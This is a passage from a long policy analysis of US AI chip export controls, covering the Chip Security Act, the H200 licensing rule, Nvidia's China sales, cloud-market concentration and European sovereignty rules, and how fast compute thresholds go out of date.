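In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, backed by the White House, that removed another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. Eastland notes that the administration usually seeks its last changes while negotiators reconcile the House and Senate versions. The Chip Security Act had already survived that stage, so it was likely to become law.

The final wording matters most for the reporting duty. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Act as requiring chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users. If that is accurate, negotiators have kept or restored a firm duty, whereas reporting was optional in June.

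### A licence to operate

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, wants a stricter law. He cosponsors the Chip Security Act and says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet its tracking requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In 2025 he was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing chips without a proper licence from starting up (Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). According to a copy of the story on the SemiWiki forum, preventing startup would be technically harder than verifying location.

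One possible design uses the chip's cryptographic identity. At start-up, the firmware would check for a digitally signed permit containing that identity and an expiry date, and the chip would not run without one. A smuggler could not forge a permit, so a diverted chip would stop working when its existing permit ran out. Officials would no longer have to find the chip to stop its use.

The expiry date would be difficult to set. If permits lasted for years, a smuggled chip would remain useful for most of its life, but if they lasted for days, an error in the registry or a failure at the issuing office could shut down lawful data centres. A chip that checked its permit only at start-up could keep running after the permit expired, until somebody restarted it. Foreign governments would also have reason to object, because the United States could switch off computers on their territory by declining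 to renew the permits.

Operating licences would not solve the problem of front companies either. A front that deceived the licensing office could obtain valid permits, just as Huawei's suppliers apparently obtained real TSMC dies. Officials could refuse to renew the permits once they discovered the deception, but they have no such control over a chip that needs no permit. Foster would probably need a separate law to require these licences, because a chip that won't start without a permit is very close to the kill switch that the June text would not direct Commerce to require.

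## The case for selling with fewer conditions

Licences, customer checks and tracking make American AI chips slower or harder to buy. Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association (the US chip industry's trade body) and some US officials warn that buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei instead. They accept that some sales are too dangerous to allow, but they want light conditions on the rest.

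Much of their case is about software. Most AI programmers have learned to use Nvidia's chips and CUDA, the company's programming tools. An operator that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code and retrain its engineers. Few would do this while they can easily buy from Nvidia, but an operator that has already switched has little reason to come back, so a temporary restriction could permanently lose Nvidia a customer. The US government would lose influence too, since it cannot withhold American chips from an operator that no longer wants them. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He had by then returned as Nvidia's chief executive, 11 days after leaving the job.

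The other argument is that wide sales help pay for the next chip, since designing one costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $7.1 billion on research and development in the three months to July. Huang has estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call. Each sale that Huawei loses to Nvidia also leaves Huawei with less money to improve its chips. Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China* reports that White House AI adviser David Sacks and several other officials thought selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up.

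Nvidia and its allies also object that tracking could weaken chip security and that compliance costs fall hardest on small operators. Later sections cover both objections.

### The H200 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is a Hopper-generation chip, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It is almost six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could lawfully sell in China, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Officials hoped to slow China's push for its own chips while still withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

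The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. It must also have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, does not.

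The H100 is also below both limits, so the Shenzhen company in the earlier example could have its purchase reviewed case by case if the seller met all the conditions. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants the chips for a data centre elsewhere, so the Shenzhen company could get H200s more easily in China than in Malaysia.

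Under the rule, the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau can be no more than 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, for instance, it could send up to one million to China. The count starts when the product first went on sale, so the cap is looser for a chip with years of American sales than for a recent one. The cap doesn't limit China's total computing power, because each qualifying product apparently has its own allowance.

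The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory chooses the sample and confirms that the chips' speed, memory and connections do not exceed what the exporter declared. This should catch an exporter who tries to pass off a more powerful chip as an H200, but it does not show where the chips go after delivery. Bringing the chips to the United States also lets the government collect a 25% tariff on them, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains.

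The consignee, the company that receives the chips, must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter sends BIS a description of the screening and the site's physical security, along with a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Military users and parties on the Entity List may not use the chips remotely. If the consignee rents out the chips, it needs BIS's permission to pass the parameters of models trained on them to undisclosed users.

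A Chinese cloud company has to enforce the condition on parameters against Chinese customers, and BIS would struggle to check whether it did.

### What Nvidia sold and why it stopped

The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but China did not approve large imports. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the stockpile equalled about half the computing power Anthropic used in December 2025. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and small quantities had entered China through intermediaries.

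Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say how much of this came from the H200. The total was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. It cannot account for the whole stockpile of 600,000 chips, because each chip would have sold for $4,000, far below any plausible price.

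On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Beijing's reluctance is the most likely reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had already largely refused H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). In August, Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre chips out of its sales forecast for the quarter. American politics may also have contributed. Kress spoke a day after BIS released the remote-access rule, and Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day.

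Washington removed the presumption of denial and the expected sales still did not follow, which is a problem for supporters of wider sales. They can reply that Beijing distrusts American suppliers because the United States has cut off chip supplies before. They may be right, but then relaxing the conditions now will not quickly restore the market.

### Whether buyers turn to Chinese chips

Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $7.1 billion in 2021, or 26% of its total, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). It fell to $5.8 billion in 2022, when the controls began, then rose to $17.1 billion in 2024. China's share had fallen to 13% by then because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew much faster. The drop in share therefore overstates how much business Nvidia lost to the early controls.

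Data-centre chip sales to China did fall in 2025, and by that autumn they were essentially nil, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Kress said large orders never came because of "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Her explanation offers some support for the substitution claim. But Beijing had also barred Chinese technology companies and government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips, so the figures don't measure how many buyers left because of American conditions.

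Chinese companies' behaviour suggests many would still prefer Nvidia. ByteDance and Alibaba sought large H200 orders as soon as Trump announced the change. CNA reports that the two companies and Tencent later ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with US controls, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. Buyers with an equally good Chinese alternative would have no reason to pay that much. Leading Chinese AI laboratories had also found ways to use Blackwell chips outside China, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. Buyers facing US restrictions can therefore look for other ways to get access to American chips before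 settling for Chinese ones.

The best evidence that US conditions make buyers switch is that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began to move spending after the remote-access rule, but the Chinese government was also pressing them to buy domestic chips. No operator outside China appears to have said publicly that it replaced Nvidia's chips with Huawei's because of those conditions.

Huawei may also have had few chips to spare for foreign buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. His estimate is too old to show what Huawei could export in late 2026, but Chinese chips were still scarce at home that December.

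On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 80% of the H200's rate and a third of the B200's. In training, it seems to trail the H200 by more than that. People familiar with Chinese companies' plans told Reuters in late 2025 that no domestic chip matched the H200 for training and that Chinese chips were better suited to running finished models. Nvidia's software accounts for part of the difference.

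Huawei can narrow the gap by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system combines 384 of its 910C chips and, on paper, performs about 1.7 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, the GB200. But it needs more than five times as many chips and about four times as much power. A country with plenty of electricity might accept the higher power use, but each large system also uses up more of Huawei's limited chip output. Nvidia has since begun shipping a newer generation, Vera Rubin.

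### The reply from scarcity

Supporters of controls argue that a refused sale costs Nvidia little while chips are scarce, because another customer will buy them. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress said the backlog of orders was large enough that the rule would not affect total revenue. She had an incentive to reassure investors, but Nvidia also forecast record revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, with none of it from data-centre chips in China, according to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026).

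The H200 was scarce in late 2025 because Nvidia had shifted production to newer chips. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to add capacity for Chinese orders. Hopper chips such as the H200 use the same TSMC manufacturing process as Blackwell chips, according to Institute for Progress research cited by Asianet Newsable, so more H200s for China could have meant fewer Blackwells for everyone else. BIS's condition on factory capacity addresses this risk.

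Scarcity also weakens the argument about research. In a single quarter, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development and returned about $26 billion to shareholders. It could pay for more research without selling more chips to China.

For some supporters of controls, the military risk matters more than Nvidia's revenue. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, called advanced chips "the one thing holding China back in AI", according to Asia Financial. Entities linked to China's military sought H200s through unofficial channels, according to a Reuters review of tenders and academic papers cited by Business Day.

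The scarcity reply is less convincing on market share. If Nvidia sells a chip in Texas that a Thai operator wanted, its revenue is unchanged, but the Thai operator may start building on Huawei's technology. UA.News notes that Nvidia could eventually lose customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Huawei's own chip shortage limits that risk for now, but the risk would grow if Huawei had chips to export, especially if its software also improved.

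### Evidence that would separate the two claims

The five countries that have needed licences since November 2026 could provide a natural test of whether conditions drive buyers away. If they do, operators there should buy more Chinese chips than operators in similar countries without the new licence requirement, and the gap should open only after the rule took effect. The comparison would need to count deliveries, since a company can threaten to switch to win easier terms. If Nvidia sells the refused chips elsewhere, its total deliveries should not fall and other customers should wait less. Unsold Nvidia chips would be a sign that scarcity had ended.

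The Hong Kong stockpile could provide another test. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s and orders for Huawei's chips then fell, supporters of sales would have good evidence that American chips take business from Huawei. If Huawei still sold everything it made, the H200s would mainly have added to China's computing power. Chinese rules on domestic purchases would complicate the result, because they might force companies to keep buying from Huawei.

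### The AI Overwatch Act

The main opposing bill is the AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. The H200 is a generation older, so the ban would not cover it. BIS already presumes it will deny licenses for Blackwell sales to China, and Trump has repeatedly supported keeping those chips from Chinese buyers, so the ban would mainly stop this president or the next from changing the policy quickly.

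The Act would also give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The White House added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, which could resolve some of the doubts about BIS's authority over remote access. Like the Chip Security Act, the Act was set to go into the annual defence bill.

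Banks also wrote the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips. When Huang said at the December hearing that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had lobbied against the bill. Huang replied that he did not know its details.

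## The case against relying on a few large providers

Some critics object that trusted-operator rules favour the largest cloud companies, which already supply, finance and compete with AI developers. Governments outside the United States also object that most of those companies are subject to American law.

### What compliance costs a small operator

Part of the cost of checking customers is the same for every operator. Each needs a compliance officer, screening software, an annual audit and lawyers to keep up with the rules, whether it owns 2,000 chips or 500,000. As a hypothetical example, suppose this costs $3 million a year, and checking each large customer costs another $20,000. An H100 rents for $2 an hour and is rented 70% of the time, so it earns about $12,300 a year.

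| | Large operator | Small operator |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| Large customers to check | 200 | 5 |
| Yearly cost | $7.0 million | $3.1 million |
| Cost per chip | $14 | $1,550 |
| Share of revenue | 0.1% | 12.6% |

To recover the cost, the small operator would have to charge about 25 cents more per hour for each chip, and the large one about a quarter of a cent more. Small operators could reduce this difference by paying a specialist to do the checks. If that cut the fixed cost to $400,000, the small operator would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance.

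Some rules burden more small operators than others. Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition because it covers few providers and customers. If the threshold were GPT-4's training compute, one customer would have to rent all 2,000 chips for more than nine months to reach it. The remote-access rule is harder on small firms. An operator in Warsaw with no Chinese customers may still have to document its customer checks before a supplier will ship it any chips.

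### The British cloud inquiry

Customers can protect themselves from an unfair provider by leaving, if leaving is practical. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent nearly two years investigating the cloud market, where AWS and Microsoft each take up to about 40% of customer spending, according to Morningstar's *Amazon, Microsoft harming UK competition in cloud computing*. In July 2025 the CMA concluded that both had significant market power. It blamed egress fees (charges for moving data out), technical barriers to combining services from different clouds, and Microsoft's software licences. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* reports that the CMA thought Microsoft gave customers an incentive to run Windows Server on its own cloud, Azure, rather than on a competitor's. Both companies criticised the CMA's report.

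The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended considering both companies for strategic market status, which would let the CMA set rules for how they treat customers and competitors. On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board took a softer approach. It accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on egress fees and interoperability, and decided to formally investigate only Microsoft's business software, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (2026).

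By October, AWS and Microsoft had removed transfer fees for customers changing providers and reduced them for customers using several clouds, according to the CMA. They had also begun connecting their data centres with competitors', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted more, and its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) describes a questionnaire of 19 November about two obstacles to using several clouds: managing users' identities, and moving software that runs on Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many machines. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and could still open a full cloud investigation.

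In October, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by February 2027. If it does so, the CMA could act on the licences that steer customers towards Azure. Microsoft rejects the proposal and told Bloomberg that its products work with competing services (Dhar, 2026, *UK watchdog proposes tougher scrutiny of Microsoft software*).

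Kip Meek, who chaired the cloud inquiry, called the voluntary approach "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. Both have a point. The companies have made real changes without a long legal fight, but the CMA has little protection if they reverse them.

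### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered the companies to provide information. Its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), puts the publicly reported investments at $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

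In return, the cloud companies got equity and some rights to share revenue, influence decisions or act as exclusive suppliers, though the terms varied. Much of the money came back to them as cloud spending. Anthropic, for example, reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with AWS over five years.

The cloud companies gained valuable information too. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. An internal document described one partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting AI developers' computing needs. All three cloud companies also develop AI models, so some of this information could help them compete with their partners.

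Other customers had reason to worry about favouritism. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts but were unable to commit to long contracts. Changing providers was slow even for a well-funded laboratory. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later.

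FTC staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal, and the companies' evidence covered only the period up to September 2024. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the partnerships since. Some of the ties have loosened. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI was also using chips owned by Oracle and CoreWeave.

Customer checks would add to these conflicts of interest. Suppose a cloud provider owns part of one AI laboratory and competes with another. If its partner's training run looks larger than declared, the provider has a financial reason to accept a weak explanation, because suspending the run could reduce the value of its stake. It could also delay approving the competitor's order. The FTC's evidence makes these risks plausible, but it does not show a provider abusing such checks.

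For companies that train models in their own data centres, such as Google, a regulator would need its own inspectors or an independent auditor the company could not dismiss.

### The reach of American law

In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. Under this law, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it keeps the data abroad. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, which the provider can sometimes challenge.

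An American court can order an American company to hand over a German hospital's data from a data centre the company operates in Frankfurt. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent, although he said it had not happened.

Encryption is a weaker defence for AI than for stored files. A customer can encrypt an archive and keep the key, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. But to run a model, the machine has to decrypt the model and users' requests. Confidential computing can hide them from the data-centre operator, but the customer then has to trust the chip's designer, which is usually American too.

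Some governments worry more about losing a service than about disclosure of their data. In 2025, after the US imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.

### French and European definitions of trust

France's response is SecNumCloud, a security qualification from its national cybersecurity agency. Since 2022 a qualified provider has needed a head office in the EU, and non-European shareholders can hold no more than 24% each or 39% together. French government bodies generally need this level of protection when they put especially sensitive data in a commercial cloud. American companies cannot meet the ownership limits, but they can license their technology to a French-controlled operator. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence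 company Thales, offers Google's cloud technology this way but still relies on Google for updates.

France also wanted ownership rules in an EU-wide cloud certification scheme, which the EU's cybersecurity agency has been developing since 2019. The Netherlands and several other countries resisted, partly because the rules would exclude capable suppliers. A 2024 draft dropped the rules. The scheme was still unfinished in June 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

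The European Commission reopened the argument that month by proposing the Cloud and AI Development Act. By its count, EU providers' share of the European cloud market had fallen from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Act would create four assurance levels for cloud services used by the public sector.

| Level | Main requirements in the proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty on foreign-controlled providers to report unexploited security flaws to foreign governments |
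| 2 | All staff and equipment for the service in the EU; EU certification; measures by foreign-controlled providers to block foreign access to customer data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, unless the Commission recognises the owner's country |
| 4 | EU ownership and control without exceptions; effective control over all software components |

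Nearly every cloud provider to the public sector would have to meet level 1. National governments and EU bodies would assess which services in fields such as energy, health and defence needed a higher level. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) predicts immediate and material effects on American hyperscalers. The Commission could also extend the risk assessments to private companies in some sectors.

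Level 2 depends on the unfinished certification scheme, so the long-running dispute over it could delay the law. Level 3 would be difficult for American companies to meet because the Commission could recognise only countries that cannot force cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services. The United States would struggle to meet that condition while its sanctions and export controls can require a provider to drop a customer.

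The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the Act, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). They do not appear to have adopted it as of early December 2026.

### Chinese chips for Chinese data centres

China's rules focus on the chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The government does not appear to have published or withdrawn this guidance.

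The policy helps Chinese chipmakers, but Beijing also has a security concern. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Location reporting may reduce Beijing's trust in a chip even as it increases Washington's.

Suppose an American, a French and a Chinese company each run a data centre in Lyon. The first two use Nvidia chips and the third uses Huawei's.

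| Test | American company | French company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Can buy American chips, with limits on serving restricted-country companies | The same | Needs a licence for American chips; BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's could break US rules |
| SecNumCloud | Fails the ownership test | Can qualify | Fails the ownership test |
| Proposed EU level 3 | Only if the Commission recognises the US | Can qualify | Only if the Commission recognises China |
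| Chinese state-funded projects | Its chips are not allowed | Its chips are not allowed | Its chips are allowed |

At level 2, the EU would expect the American company to avoid exposure to foreign trade controls, but US law requires it to obey US trade controls.

The French company could satisfy Washington and reach level 3 in Europe, but level 4 might be impossible with its current chips. The chips depend on CUDA, software that Nvidia controls, so the company could fail to reach level 4 if the final law counts CUDA as a component of its service. The chips also remain subject to US export controls after delivery. Replacing a data centre's American operator therefore still leaves it dependent on an American chip designer.

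### Proposed remedies

Making it easier to change providers is the least disruptive remedy. The EU's Data Act bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. Microsoft has offered free data transfers to customers leaving Azure since March 2024, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. But AI developers face other obstacles besides fees. According to the FTC, Amazon and Google offer the AI chips they design only through their own clouds. A developer that relies on those chips therefore has to rewrite software when it leaves.

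Making it easier to switch providers would also make it easier to split a training run between them, so regulators would need a way to add up a developer's computing use across providers.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator would borrow stronger tools from utility regulation, including structural separation. In a strict version, a company that rents out computing could not also own an AI developer, so Google might have to sell either its cloud business or Google DeepMind. The independent cloud company would then have less reason to favour DeepMind and could check its training runs as an outsider.

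Separation would have drawbacks. One participant in the partnerships the FTC studied estimated that designing chips jointly had improved the chips' performance for the price. Cloud companies were also by far the largest sources of money and computing for the developers in the study, so banning their investments could leave developers short of both. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator also proposes neutrality requirements, which could make providers treat all customers equally without breaking up the companies. Regulators might find unequal treatment hard to prove, for instance when a provider decides who gets a new chip first.

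Public compute would give developers another supplier. The EU is building AI factories and larger gigafactories to offer businesses and researchers broad access to advanced computing, according to IDPC's *Proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). The Commission has described plans for up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those were Nvidia B200s, the five sites together would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, less than OpenAI used in December 2025. That would support a lot of university and start-up research, but Europe would still depend on American chips.

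An independent body could hold the records from customer checks. Providers would send it each large customer's identity and chip-hours, and it would add up each customer's chip-hours across providers. Such a body could have caught the start-up in the earlier example, which split its training between two providers. Providers would not see one another's customers, and the government would receive a customer's name only if that customer's total crossed the threshold or an investigator made a lawful demand.

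The body would itself attract spies, since its records would show who was training large models and when. Foreign governments would also want to know which country's courts could order access to those records. Each country could run its own body and exchange only the totals for large customers, but they would need a common way to identify companies. No government appears to have created such a body for AI computing.

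### Duties for companies that are already large

Supporters reply that a few cloud companies became dominant without these rules, and that refusing to regulate them would leave them just as powerful, with fewer responsibilities. One view is that cloud customers also have more choice than the critics suggest. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* points out that AWS and Microsoft compete with other major suppliers, including Google, Oracle and Alibaba. Some critics of concentration also want customer checks. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, for example, proposes them alongside structural separation.

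The reply is persuasive for rules that apply only to the largest providers. A duty to keep records or protect models from theft costs those companies money that their smaller competitors don't have to spend. The reply is much less persuasive for rules that exempt large American companies from a licence their foreign competitors need, because such rules increase an existing advantage.

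## How much AI computing the rules can reach

A rule that works through data-centre operators covers only the computing those operators control. Customer checks cover rented chips, and export controls cover chips subject to US law. A compute threshold covers only jobs that use more than a set number of operations, and each year developers learn to do more without exceeding that number.

### Developers that own their data centres

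Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Excluding sales to China and to companies with no cloud business, about 16 million remain. Excluding the capacity reserved for American frontier laboratories as well leaves about 9 million that other customers can rent. Customer checks could cover between 9 and 16 million, depending on how much of the reserved capacity the laboratories rent from other companies.

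The rules reach a smaller share of the computing used by leading AI developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used 3.2 million (52%) of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five leading developers used in December 2025, and their own companies owned most of that hardware.

These three companies are American and have enormous data centres, and Congress could still require them to report training runs and admit inspectors. But no outside provider can contradict a false report. The remote-access rule doesn't help, because the Bureau of Industry and Security aimed it at data centres in third countries.

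Purchase records could partly replace a provider's records. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips Meta has bought. Google designs its own TPU chips but depends on Broadcom to help produce them. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. A regulator could ask Broadcom for the count, which would show how much computing Google could have but not what it was training.

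### Chips in China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's AI compute. The estimate adds up lawful imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad. A colleague who counted workloads instead of chips also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two compared figures only after both had finished, although ChinaTalk acknowledges that their errors might match by chance.

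Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China had acquired roughly another 1.2 million lawfully or from its own factories. Washington can slow further deliveries, whether smuggled or not, but has little control over chips already installed in China.

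That leaves very roughly 900,000 of ChinaTalk's total as rented capacity, the part the remote-access rule covers, if the two sets of estimates are comparable. The proportion is similar to the Institute for Progress's forecast that overseas data centres would supply a third of China's compute by the end of 2027.

Chinese-made chips provide a growing amount of AI computing power. IDC, a market-research firm, counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to the Russian-language article *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows increased their shipments. IDC counts weak and powerful chips equally, so its figures exaggerate how much computing power Chinese companies have added.

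Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million from Nvidia. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is half as fast as an H100, so those 1.5 million chips would equal at most 750,000 H100s. In total computing power, Nvidia's output is about 25 times larger. Huawei's main difficulty is that its manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

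Chinese data centres are smaller too. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

China's existing stock is nevertheless large enough for frontier training. A tenth of it, 280,000 H100-equivalents working at 40% utilisation for 100 days, would perform about 10²⁷ operations. That is twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. But the chips are spread across many companies, and few sites have enough of them on one network for such a run. American rules can therefore limit how many frontier models China trains and how soon, but probably can't prevent it from training one.

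### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. When it improves, developers can match an older model with less computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put the improvement at roughly two to six times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about three times a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

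Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁷ operations to train, and providers must check anyone who exceeds 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. The threshold is a tenth of what the first such model needed. If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the threshold keeps catching new models that have it for:

years = log(10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁶) ÷ log *r*

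With a threefold yearly fall, this gives 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the published range and for a threshold ten times lower.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Threshold of 10²⁶ lasts | Threshold of 10²⁵ lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months |
| Threefold | 2 years 1 month | 4 years 2 months |
| Sixfold | 1 year 3 months | 2 years 7 months |

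A threshold set exactly at 10²⁷ would start missing such models almost immediately. The lower threshold lasts twice as long but covers many more customers, including anyone who rents 8,000 H100s for 36 days.

A fixed threshold covers the most advanced models by a wider margin each year, because their training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This growth gives regulators a reason to raise the threshold, which would spare other developers the paperwork. But if they raised it fivefold a year while the compute needed for the dangerous capability fell by two-thirds a year, the gap between the two would shrink by a factor of 15 a year, and the tenfold margin would last only ten months. After that, the threshold would still cover the leading laboratories but could miss others able to build something dangerous.

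### How reliable the efficiency estimates are

Rates of improvement are hard to measure because developers rarely train the same model twice. One way is to find a newer model that matches an older one and compare the compute used to train them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year over the 21 months between the two releases.

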